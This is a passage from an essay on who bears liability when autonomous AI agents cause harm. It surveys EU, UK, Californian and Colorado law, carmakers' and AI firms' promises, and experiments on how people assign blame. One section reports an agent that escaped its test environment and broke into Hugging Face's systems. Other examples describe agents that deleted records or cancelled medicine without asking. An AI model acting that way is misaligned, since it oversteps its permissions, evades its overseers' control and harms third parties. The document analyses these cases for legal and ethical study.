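Companies can use contracts to change who pays in the end. Suppose the sole trader bought his agent from the AI company on terms that make him pay for any harm the agent does, including anything a court orders the company to pay. The patient never agreed to these terms, so they should not reduce what she can claim. But they move the cost from the company, which has the strongest reasons to bear it, to the trader, who has the weakest.

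Suppose the company has sold the same agent to 5,000 such traders. Together they place 10 million orders a year and cause about ten serious injuries, so the company could cover the injuries by charging an extra $1 an order. Under its contract, about ten traders a year instead get a $1 million bill each, while the rest pay nothing. Most of the ten will go bankrupt, and their victims will get very little.

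The company could reply that the traders agreed to this in return for a lower price. That would be a good reply if it had offered them cover for $1 an order and they had turned it down. But an agreement can be rational for both sides and still be unreasonable, as Keating illustrates with the ship in the storm. The dock's owner could have demanded almost the full value of the ship for letting it stay, and the captain would have been rational to accept. Keating calls such a demand unreasonable because it doesn't give the captain's interests the same weight as the owner's. A trader who must accept the developer's terms or go out of business is in much the captain's position.

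A contract clause that makes the deployer pay can be fair to the wholesaler even if it is unfair to the sole trader. If the wholesaler and the AI company can both bargain and insure, the agent's price will reflect who has agreed to pay for harm, and the wholesaler can choose another supplier.

### The supervisor as a crumple zone

Responsibility can also move down inside a firm to the employee closest to the accident, who may lose her job or face prosecution. Elish (2019) named this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation, because the nearest human operator takes the blame for a system she could barely control. Elish thinks this goes beyond ordinary scapegoating, because the way people design and regulate automated systems directs blame towards the operator even if nobody intends it.

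At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators made an accident much worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water. But the control room gave them no direct reading of an important water level, so they had to judge it from the level in a tank, which was misleading. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it mainly to human error.

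Aviation rules show how blame can become part of a system's design. In the United States, the pilot in command is directly responsible for the aircraft, although software does much of the flying. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed. Yet pilots tend to become less alert as automation increases, and they lose skills they rarely use.

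Elish also gives a case in which the operators escaped blame. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to its operators that it had delivered nothing. By the time the press reported this, investigators had spent months on the problem and traced it to the software. She infers that moral crumple zones are most likely to form right after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to investigate.

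On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. Investigators found that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian. The car was a Volvo, and its own automatic braking was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Video showed the safety driver looking down just before the crash, and police later said she had probably been streaming a television programme. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges.

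Uber soon settled with members of the victim's family. In 2019, a county prosecutor said there was no basis for criminal charges against the company. Later that year, federal investigators concluded that the driver's distraction was the immediate cause, but also criticised how Uber assessed risks and supervised its drivers. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

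The driver was at fault, so the law did not punish a careful person. But Uber decided how the car would brake and gave one person the job of watching a car that seldom required her to step in. Some lapses of attention are certain in such a job. Keating cites a 1970 US government report which found that even "good" drivers in Washington made at least nine errors in five minutes. If a firm relies on people never looking away to keep its activity safe, their lapses are a typical risk of that activity, and the firm should bear most of the cost even when an individual lapse is blameworthy.

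The wholesaler's supervisor has a much stronger defence, because she read every alert. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), which is about AI agents that write software, lists what a supervisor needs to be in control: the authority to stop an action, access to the relevant information, tools to change what is happening, and time to use them. The paper recommends testing these powers before any incident, using the supervisor's own account rather than an administrator's. If she lacks them, the firm should give responsibility to whoever has them, which at the wholesaler is the director.

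None of the arguments for charging a faultless deployer justifies charging the supervisor. Her salary doesn't rise with the agent's savings, she didn't decide to expose patients to it, and she couldn't have refused without risking her job. She also can't raise the price of medicine to cover an injury.

### When an assignment is only convenient

The supervisor is nevertheless an easy person to hold responsible. Her name is on the records, and she can't afford the wholesaler's lawyers. The sole trader is easy to find for similar reasons. Making someone bear the cost of a blameless accident starts to look merely convenient when that person lacks one or more of the following:

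- a real choice about whether and how to use the agent;
- a gain from using it;
- influence over how likely it is to hurt someone;
- the means to insure against the harm or spread its cost.

It may still be fair to make a deployer pay when one of these reasons doesn't apply. The charity gains nothing from its helpline, but if it chose the agent, decides which calls the agent takes and can afford insurance, it is still better placed to bear the loss than an injured caller. Influence over the risk probably matters more than gain, because charging someone who can't affect the risk won't make anyone safer.

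Insurance is usually easier to supply than choice, gain or influence. If an insurer would cover the sole trader for a little more than $2,000 a year, he could treat the agent much as he treats his van, and it would be fair to expect him to pay the premium even though he had little choice about buying the agent. Insurance would do less for the supervisor, who would still lack all three. If the wholesaler bought her a policy, the wholesaler would just be paying for the accident indirectly.

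## What the law requires of deployers and what companies have volunteered

Under the law in December 2026, a careful wholesaler would probably owe the patient nothing in England or California. In the European Union, the patient might get compensation from the agent's developer, not the wholesaler. Most of the new rules on AI and liability help victims of careless firms or defective products, and a deployer that took reasonable care can usually still refuse to pay.

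### Defective software in the European Union

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. (The original date was 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May 2026.) A 1985 directive still covers older products. The new directive counts software as a product, so people injured by a defective AI agent can claim compensation without proving that anyone was negligent.

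The manufacturer is the first to pay. If it is based outside the EU, the victim can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's representative in the EU. A shop or online marketplace may have to pay if it can't tell the victim within a month which company to pursue.

Deployers are not on this list, but a deployer counts as a manufacturer if it

- develops an agent for its own use,
- puts its own name on someone else's agent and presents itself as the maker, or
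- substantially modifies an agent outside the maker's control and then puts it into service.

The AI company that runs an online pharmacy with its own agent would therefore be liable for a defect. The wholesaler bought its agent, so it would be liable only in certain cases, such as if it had changed the agent's purpose in a way that created a danger the developer had not foreseen. The sole trader, who uses the agent as he bought it, would not be liable.

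The patient would have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused her injury. The engineers found no bug, but the legal test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider, among other things, how the product may change as it learns and how connected products can be expected to affect it. An agent that cancels epilepsy medicine without asking anyone might well fail this test. The developer could reply that its agent makes fewer mistakes than human buyers and that nobody is entitled to expect perfection.

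The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Once the patient has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to hand over relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It must also presume one if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that a defect is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption. These rules would help a patient sue a company that was hiding its test results, but only if the directive covers that company.

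The developer's most important defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the developer's control. EU countries may keep existing laws that rule out this defence, or pass new ones for specific kinds of product. Where the defence is still available, it protects developers in the cases most likely to leave a responsibility gap.

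The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not the losses of a business whose orders an agent cancelled. A contract cannot reduce what the injured person may claim. If the liable company is bankrupt, the country may compensate the injured person through a special scheme, preferably one not funded by taxpayers.

The EU once considered going further. In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The AI Liability Directive that the European Commission proposed in 2022 kept fault as the basis of liability and would mainly have helped victims obtain evidence and prove that a firm's fault had led to the harm. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw even this more modest proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

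National laws on other kinds of liability remain in force, and an old French rule might apply to deployers. Under Article 1242 of the French Civil Code, whoever has custody of a thing is liable for the damage it does, and since a court decision in 1930 they cannot avoid liability by proving they were careful. Custody means having the use, direction and control of the thing. It is uncertain whether software counts as a thing under this rule, and whether a firm that runs an autonomous agent has the required control over it.

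### Self-driving cars in Britain

Britain has enacted a clearer rule that requires neither fault nor a defect but applies only to vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. Some public bodies do not have to insure their vehicles, and they pay as owners if they don't. A police force that deployed an uninsured self-driving van would therefore have to pay for accidents the van caused while driving itself, however careful the force had been.

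The insurer pays less if the victim was careless. It can refuse to pay an insured owner who caused the accident by making prohibited changes to the software or by failing to install an update he should have known was critical to safety. After paying, the insurer can claim the money back from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) recommends similar insurance for AI agents, because victims get their money quickly and the companies can argue afterwards about who should have prevented the accident.

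The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself, although she must take over when the car properly signals her to. The government can authorise a car to drive itself only if a company with a good reputation and sound finances takes general responsibility for how it drives. This is similar to Champagne and Tonkens's rule that nobody may use a robot until someone has signed to accept responsibility for it. But the company does not agree to be blamed for every crash. It faces penalties for breaking its regulatory duties and commits a crime if, for example, it gives false information about safety. In 2025, the government said it expected the Act to be fully in force in the second half of 2027.

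Interface proposes applying the same principle to AI agents, on a five-level scale of autonomy. The user would be mainly liable for agents at the lowest levels, and developers would take on more liability as autonomy increased. This would suit the sole trader, who has about as much control as a passenger, but it would suit the wholesaler less well, because the wholesaler still decides how much work to give the agent.

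### Other accidents under English law

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of leading lawyers and academics, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on how English law applies to AI. It deals with harm that nobody caused deliberately, and the taskforce concluded that no special liability law was needed. The statement does not bind the courts, but it will probably influence them.

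A contract between the parties usually decides who pays. The patient has no contract with the wholesaler, so she would normally have to prove negligence. If no one was at fault, "the risk of harm lies where it falls", according to a passage quoted in Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), so she would bear the loss. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) explains that Britain's strict liability for defective products usually covers AI only when it is part of a physical object. This liability could cover a robot in the wholesaler's warehouse but not the purchasing agent, although the Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, is reviewing this.

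In the statement, the taskforce thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for what an AI system did autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Freshfields reports this as part of the discussion of causation, which concerns whether the system's own decision breaks the link between a company's conduct and the harm. On that reading, a careless wholesaler could not escape liability to the patient by pointing to the agent's decision, but a careful one could still argue that it had not been negligent.

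The statement also counts against treating agents as employees. Under English law, an employer is vicariously liable only when another person is liable for the harm, and an AI system is not a person. An employer can still be liable if an employee uses AI carelessly.

English law comes closest to holding a careful deployer liable when the deployer has a non-delegable duty. This is a duty to protect particular people, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, and the organisation cannot pass it on to anyone else. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the taskforce thinks an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable if AI causes the harm the organisation had to prevent, even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

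This could produce different results for equally careful deployers. If a hospital used the purchasing agent in its own pharmacy and one of its patients missed a dose, the hospital would probably have to pay. The wholesaler would not, because it has never treated the patient and probably owes her no such duty. The difference makes some sense, since patients entrust themselves to hospitals, not wholesalers.

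The taskforce thinks that professionals such as doctors could also be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it. As using AI becomes more common, it will be harder to say that a careful professional chose to take the risk of using it.

### Ruling out the excuse that the AI did it

The best-known ruling against a deployer came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about fares. It told him he could buy a ticket at the ordinary price and apply for the bereavement discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow applications after the journey.

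In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", rejected it, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate. The ruling therefore does not extend liability to deployers who take reasonable care.

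California has put a similar principle into a statute, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which applies to anyone who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed someone. A defendant sued over that harm may not argue that the AI caused it autonomously, but may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others, and use any other defence. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* compares the law with a line from 1979 IBM training materials, that a computer can never be held accountable, and concludes that those who deploy it may be held accountable instead.

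That may be a smaller change than it sounds. The wholesaler could not argue in a Californian court that the agent had acted by itself, but it could still argue that it had tested the agent for six months and that no reasonable firm would have expected this mistake. The forbidden defence and the argument about foreseeability may rest on the same fact, that the agent worked out its own way of freeing up money, so courts will have to decide when evidence about foreseeability amounts to the forbidden defence.

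Colorado's new law addresses how developers and deployers share liability, but only for claims of unlawful discrimination. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026 to replace a broader law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, such as those about credit, education and employment.

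In such a case, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires courts to divide fault between developer and deployer according to how much each contributed to the violation. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer had intended, advertised or agreed to. Suppose a bank buys fraud-detection software and uses it to reject job applicants. If the developer never offered it for that purpose, only the bank can be liable.

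The law also voids some indemnities, which are contract terms that promise to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. In most cases, a developer or deployer whose own conduct resulted in discrimination can't use an indemnity to make the other pay for it, though both may still buy insurance. The rule would protect someone like the sole trader from one-sided terms, but only in discrimination cases. This law doesn't stop a firm from making its customers pay for injuries.

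Colorado's law requires more of deployers on explanations than on payment. When a decision goes against someone, the deployer must tell her what role the software played and how to find out more. She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, and the deployer must agree if doing so is commercially reasonable. She does not have to show that anyone was at fault. This is a modest legal version of answerability that requires no apology and has an exception for trade secrets. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a person who gets no explanation cannot sue for one under it.

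The law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but a lawsuit by the AI developer xAI could delay it. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended because of the suit, which xAI had filed against the earlier law.

### Singapore and Hong Kong

In May 2026, IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator, published a paper by a working group of lawyers on who bears the loss when safeguards fail and an AI agent acts unexpectedly. The paper covers civil liability and, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026), makes no specific policy recommendations. An article in the Solicitors Journal says the working group discussed strict liability as one option, along with the worry that it would treat careful and careless firms alike.

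The same article describes a Singaporean case about automated cryptocurrency trading, *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a failure in the exchange's systems led to trades at about 250 times the market price. The majority of the court considered what the programmer knew when he wrote the trading program to decide whether there had been a mistake that could undo the contracts. That approach works for a program that follows fixed rules, but it would be much less useful for an AI agent that works out how to reach a goal after its developers have finished.

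Hong Kong's banking regulator takes an approach closer to command, telling banks that their boards and senior managers "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". But the *Solicitors Journal* warns against confusing this with liability. A regulator may demand an explanation from a director without a court making her pay damages, which is roughly the treatment Kiener favors.

### Who pays under each rule

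| Rule | Who pays | What the victim must show | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU product liability directive | Manufacturer, and sometimes an importer, seller or modifier | A defect that caused the harm | Nobody could have discovered the defect; the victim was at fault |
| French rule on things in one's custody | Whoever has custody, if the rule covers software | That the thing caused the harm | An outside event nobody could have foreseen or prevented; the victim was at fault |
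| Britain's 2018 Act on self-driving vehicles | Insurer, or an exempt public owner | That the vehicle caused the accident while driving itself | The victim was careless |
| English law as the UK taskforce describes it | Usually whoever was negligent | Negligence, unless there is a non-delegable duty | Reasonable care; harm of that kind was unforeseeable |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The airline | Negligence | Reasonable care |
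| California's AB 316 | Whoever is liable under existing law | Whatever existing law requires | Any except that the AI acted autonomously |
| Colorado's 2026 law | Developer and deployer, according to fault | Unlawful discrimination | For developers, a use they had not intended, advertised or agreed to |

Only the French and British rules clearly allow a victim to recover compensation from a careful deployer or its insurer without showing fault or a defect. The British rule covers only vehicles, and the French one may not apply to software. English non-delegable duties could have a similar effect in places such as hospitals.

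### Carmakers' promises

Companies can also accept more liability than the law imposes, and carmakers have made the boldest promises to do so. The law firm Mills & Reeve notes that the UK statement treats responsibilities people take on voluntarily through contracts as a separate source of liability.

In October 2015, Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, said that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Volvo did not sell such a car at the time. Erik Coelingh, a senior engineer at Volvo, told the BBC that the promise covered only accidents caused by a flaw in the car's design. If the customer misused the technology or another driver caused the crash, that person would be liable. On this reading, Volvo had promised little more than product liability law might have required, although a public promise could spare victims a long dispute.

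Mercedes-Benz made a similar commitment in 2022 for Drive Pilot, which drives the car in slow motorway traffic. The driver may look away from the road but must take over within ten seconds if the system signals her to. If she doesn't, she may be liable for what follows. Liability therefore depends largely on the handover, and Elish found in aviation that the human tends to get the blame at that point.

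The Chinese carmaker BYD went further in 2025, though for a much smaller risk. It promised to pay for accidents in China that happened while its cars were parking themselves, so owners would not have to claim on their own insurance. Parking accidents are usually cheap and seldom hurt anyone, so BYD could estimate the cost and include it in the price of its cars. Making the same promise for motorway driving would be a greater commitment.

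These promises are all about money. No named director offered to take the blame, as Champagne and Tonkens would require, and none of the companies promised to visit the injured or explain an accident to them. But the promises show that some firms will agree in advance to pay when they control the technology and can predict how much they will owe, which is also when it seems fairest to make them pay.

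### Copyright indemnities and terms of service

AI companies have made a different kind of promise to business customers about copyright. In September 2023, Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and to pay any damages or settlement. Google and OpenAI made similar promises within two months. Microsoft reasoned that because it charged for the product, it should take responsibility for the resulting legal trouble instead of the customer. Keating gives much the same reason for making those who gain from a risk pay for it.

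Microsoft's promise applies only if customers use the filters and other safeguards built into the product and do not try to produce infringing material. OpenAI likewise excluded customers who knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, or who had switched off its safety features. A company that makes such a promise agrees to cover a cost that its customer may have incurred blamelessly, without accepting blame itself. Because the promise is made to the customer, the copyright holder still has to win her case or settle.

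These indemnities would not help the wholesaler, because the patient's claim is not about copyright. But the developer could make a similar promise to pay for any injury its agent causes, as long as the deployer has set the agent to ask a person before it cancels a medicine. The wholesaler would then have a strong reason to keep that safeguard on, and the developer would have a reason to make it work.

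Ordinary terms of service tend to move costs in the opposite direction. OpenAI's December 2024 terms of use for customers outside Europe limited the company's total liability to $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous year, whichever was more. They also required businesses to cover OpenAI's costs if outsiders sued over the businesses' use of the service. Under such terms, the company accepts no blame, no duty to explain and very little of the cost.

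Suppose the wholesaler pays its developer $60,000 a year under a contract with a similar limit, and a court orders the wholesaler to pay an injured patient $1 million. Even if the agent was badly designed, the wholesaler might recover only $60,000 from the developer and have to pay the other $940,000 itself. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes deployers and the makers of AI applications as a "squeezed middle", because they may be unable to pass their liability on to their suppliers.

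### After an agent broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed an accident involving an agent it had both developed and deployed. During a security test, the agent escaped its controlled environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Nobody had told the agent to do this, but it was pursuing the goal of the test.

Disclosing the intrusion gave Hugging Face and the public part of the explanation that answerability requires. A fuller explanation would cover why OpenAI ran the test as it did and what it has changed since. But a company can disclose an accident, and even explain it fully, without accepting blame or offering to pay. A carmaker's pledge, by contrast, commits the company to pay before any accident happens but doesn't commit it to explain one.

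In *AI liability enters the real world*, Penningtons Manches Cooper considers the intrusion alongside the UK statement and expects that judges would not accept "the AI did it" as an answer. They would ask whether OpenAI had put adequate controls on the agent, monitored it properly and dealt with foreseeable risks. These are ordinary negligence questions. If OpenAI left open an escape route that a careful laboratory would have closed, it was at fault and there was no responsibility gap.

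OpenAI called the intrusion unprecedented. That description might help a defendant in an English court, where it matters whether that kind of harm was foreseeable. But the argument can't work for later intrusions, because every laboratory that tests an agent's hacking skills has now had a warning.

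## Whether blame reaches the deployer and makes anyone more careful

Most replies to the responsibility gap depend on two factual claims. One is that people will hold the deployer responsible instead of the nearest employee or the victim. The other is that deployers who expect this will take more care. Several experiments from 2026 show whom people blame when an AI system does harm. The evidence on whether expecting blame makes people more careful is older and comes mostly from other industries.

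### Where mock jurors put the AI's share

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four stories about accidents involving generative AI. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

In the story closest to the wholesaler's case, a restaurant owner shares a web server with a neighbour who runs an electronics shop. The restaurant owner asks an AI agent to fix his slow website. The agent finds that the server is full, assumes that order records more than a week old are useless, and deletes them without asking. Most of the records belonged to the neighbour, who loses $100,000.

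The jurors judged their stories in three phases:

1. They divided the fault among the victim, the user who gave the AI its task, the company behind the AI, and the AI itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and they divided the fault again among the other three.
3. They learned how their percentages would determine who paid, with a calculator on the screen, and divided the fault once more.

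Of the 190 jurors who passed the researchers' checks on both stories, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. Jurors did so in almost 40% of judgments on the two stories where the company's system had helped cause the harm, but much less often in the other two. Jurors who thought of AI systems as having feelings or self-control were hardly more likely than others to blame the AI.

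In the second phase, jurors had to give the AI's share of the blame to someone else. Three jurors started with the same figures for a story about a leaked manuscript, including 15% for the AI, but their final figures differed.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1, all three jurors | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Phase 2, juror who gave the AI's share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
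| Phase 2, juror who spread it in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Phase 2, juror who moved it to the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

Each proportional figure is a party's original share divided by the 85% that did not belong to the AI. For example, 40 divided by 85 is about 47%. The last juror gave the victim and the user much more than their proportional shares, and gave the company less than its original share. If the law reduces compensation by the victim's share of the fault, a victim who lost $100,000 could recover $90,000 when the company absorbs the AI's share, but only $75,000 under the last juror's verdict.

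How often this happened depends on the measure. Jurors blamed the AI in 97 judgments, and in 71 of these (73%) the victim, the user or both ended up with noticeably more fault than before. But that count includes jurors who spread the AI's share among the others in proportion to their existing fault, perhaps only to make the numbers add up to 100. Leaving out two judgments that gave the AI all the fault, the victim or user gained more than a proportional share in 26 of 95 (27%), or about 7% of all judgments in the study. Most jurors who blamed the AI did not pass its whole share to the company, but only a minority singled out the victim or the user.

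Nguyen and colleagues call the company the "deployer", but in their stories it also built the AI. The restaurant owner is more like our wholesaler, because he put the agent to work for his own business. When jurors moved the agent's blame to him, the blame reached the deployer in the sense that matters to our patient.

They also describe any blame the company does not absorb as "leaking", but they use this only as a benchmark and do not insist that the company should take all the blame. Anyone who thinks that only those at fault may be blamed would reject the benchmark, because a mistake by the AI does not prove that the company was careless. Although the jurors had learned that fault requires a lack of care, one of them reasoned, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." That is an argument for strict liability, but the juror used it to decide how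 much the company was at fault. A careful company might therefore lose a negligence case if enough jurors reasoned this way.

Learning who would pay changed very few verdicts. In some American states, a victim who bears half or more of the fault gets nothing. One juror who learned of this rule lowered a victim's share of the fault from 50% to 49%, which would have let the victim recover $51,000. But when jurors had learned of a rule with a threshold like this, they moved the victim's share across it in only 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 when they had not. Those who explained the change tended to give a new argument about the facts and did not mention the money.

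Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make careless companies and careless users of generative AI jointly liable without leading many jurors to find fault where there was none. The victim could then collect the whole award from whichever had money. Joint liability would help when jurors shift blame to a user who can't pay, but not when they shift it to the victim. It would not help our patient either, because it covers only careless defendants.

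### The nurse, the IT staff and the board

Inside an organisation, blame can fall on an employee and never reach those who chose the system. *In the loop, out of sync*, a 2026 conference paper, describes two experiments about a hospital where an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low priority and the patient dies. A nurse operates the system, which the IT staff designed and the hospital's board commissioned.

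In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, in which the nurse had to approve each of the AI's decisions, stepped in only when necessary, or was not involved. People held the nurse, the IT staff and the board about as responsible in the first version as in the second. Removing the nurse made a very large difference to her responsibility rating, presumably by lowering it, and a smaller difference to the ratings of the IT staff and the board. The AI's rating was much the same in all three versions.

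The people in this experiment did not treat approving and monitoring as quite different jobs, although firms and regulators often do. The wholesaler's supervisor mostly monitors. If the firm had previously asked her to approve every order, the move to monitoring would have reduced her control over the agent but, it seems, not the blame she would receive.

The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the hospital had designed its system. It judged the design by two conditions that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set for meaningful human control. The system must respond to the considerations that the people in charge think decisive, and its behaviour must be traceable to someone who understands what it can and cannot do. When the system did not meet these conditions, people blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they did not blame the nurse any less.

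Even if the engineers had found that the purchasing agent was badly designed, people might still have blamed the supervisor along with the director. Whether the system met the conditions accounted for only about 3% of the variation in how much people blamed the board, and about 2% for the IT staff. How close someone was to the accident seems to have mattered a great deal, much as Elish found with moral crumple zones.

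### Whether people blame the human or the AI

Earlier experiments on cars had mixed results. In 2020, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed an automated driver less than a human one when both made mistakes, but in 2021 Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in the situations tested.

Two experimental papers from 2026 also seem to disagree at first. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in all. Participants read about a bank employee who processed loans with either an AI or another person. Something went wrong, such as discrimination against applicants, and the story didn't show which of the two had caused it.

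People held the employee more responsible when the teammate was an AI, by 7 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. They did so even when they had to imagine being the employee, although people usually try to shift blame away from themselves. Nyilasy and colleagues think this happens because people see an AI as having little freedom at work, since it follows instructions and stays within limits that others set. They did not preregister the four studies, but they found the effect in all of them.

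In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI system that made money for its user by hacking into bank accounts. The table gives average blame ratings for the user and the AI, each on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Who decided what | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
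| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |

Whether the AI had chosen the method made a big difference, but whether it had also chosen the goal made hardly any. When Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story, participants saw the user as less of a cause of the harm, but they did not see the AI as less of one.

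These results are compatible. People blame the AI when they know it chose the harmful step, and blame the human working with it when they don't know who made the mistake. The engineers' records show that the agent chose to cancel the order, so publishing them early should protect the wholesaler's buyer as well as the supervisor. But a court can't make the agent pay, so blaming it doesn't help the patient unless people later shift the blame to a firm.

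### What short stories leave out

Participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs and gave numbers. They had lost nothing themselves, and nobody would lose a job over their answers. Nguyen's jurors each decided alone, without hearing witnesses or arguing with each other as real jurors do. They were also an unusual sample, since all of them had at least a bachelor's degree and plenty of practice with online studies. Of the 312 people who opened the survey, 94 did not finish it.

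More importantly for responsibility gaps, the stories do not clearly describe accidents without fault. The hospital death was preventable, and the restaurant owner could have told the agent that the server held his neighbour's files. People who blame someone in these stories may have noticed carelessness. We would learn more from a story in which investigators rule out carelessness, with participants allowed to answer that nobody deserves blame.

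The stories also can't show what people do once they are responsible. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, came a little closer by giving 274 people a task. They watched videos from a delivery drone and had seven seconds in each of ten emergencies to choose what it should do. Software blocked the options it classified as unsafe, leaving some people with six choices and others with four, two or one. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

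People with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than the others did, but they had made better decisions in the earlier emergencies because the software always left the correct option open. Having six options rather than two made no significant difference to feelings of responsibility or to performance. These results might not hold with real drones or less reliable software, and Faas and colleagues stress that their participants had little experience and faced no real consequences. But a firm should not assume that making its supervisor feel more responsible will make its agent safer.

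### Sparing colleagues and playing safe

Champagne and Tonkens expect the threat of blame to make the volunteer who signs more careful, and Taddeo and Blanchard hope their moral gambit will have a similar effect. Chomanski doubts that this would happen in real institutions. He argues that they might let the volunteer off, which would make the threat empty, or punish him and make officials too cautious.

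His main example of leniency is an American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan. It killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine other civilians, seven of them children. The Pentagon first said the strike had prevented an attack by Islamic State, but admitted in September that it was a tragic mistake. An investigation found no violation of the law and left any discipline to commanders. In December, the defence secretary accepted two senior generals' advice to punish nobody.

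Chomanski thinks this is what we should expect when an institution judges its own members. American military investigations depend heavily on reports from the soldiers involved, and a commander decides whether a case goes to trial, even if it might reflect badly on him. Voters and politicians know little about such operations, and few reporters cover the Pentagon full time. If the same commanders had to decide the consequences for an officer who had lost a moral gambit, they might well impose none.

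The Kabul strike supports this objection only if somebody was at fault. If everyone involved took proper care, and only people at fault may be blamed, then the generals were right to punish nobody. But the public can't easily tell whether everyone took proper care when the people deciding are colleagues of those under investigation. Nobody had accepted responsibility for the strike in advance, either. If someone had signed for it, the families would at least have had a name, and doing nothing would have been more embarrassing for the Pentagon.

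Chomanski compares the officer with a drug regulator to show how officials might become too cautious. A regulator who approves a dangerous drug has easily identified victims and is blamed, but patients who die waiting for a good drug seldom know that he could have saved them. In the early 1980s, a team at the US Food and Drug Administration was ready to approve a form of human insulin, the first drug made by gene-splicing, after four months, when reviews took more than two and a half years on average. According to the team's leader, Henry Miller, his supervisor agreed that the evidence was convincing but refused to sign because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. Miller got the signature from the supervisor's boss while the supervisor was on holiday.

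An officer who must answer for an autonomous weapon may likewise leave it unused when it would have saved lives. Soldiers do sometimes seem to hold back because they fear blame. After the massacre at Srebrenica in 1995, the United Nations gave most of its peacekeeping missions a mandate to protect civilians, by force if necessary. Peacekeepers have rarely used force, partly because they fear being punished for acting but not for failing to act, according to two international lawyers whom Chomanski quotes. He accepts that there were other reasons too.

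An institution is unlikely to be both too lenient and too harsh about the same accident, but it could be too lenient with generals and too harsh with junior staff. The wholesaler could reduce the risk of excessive caution by making the director answer for the human buyers' mistakes as well as the agent's. Leniency is harder to correct from inside the firm, because the firm itself decides whether to discipline its director. A patient with a legal right to compensation can claim it even if the firm thinks no one should suffer for the accident.

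### Toxic spills and Texas oil wells

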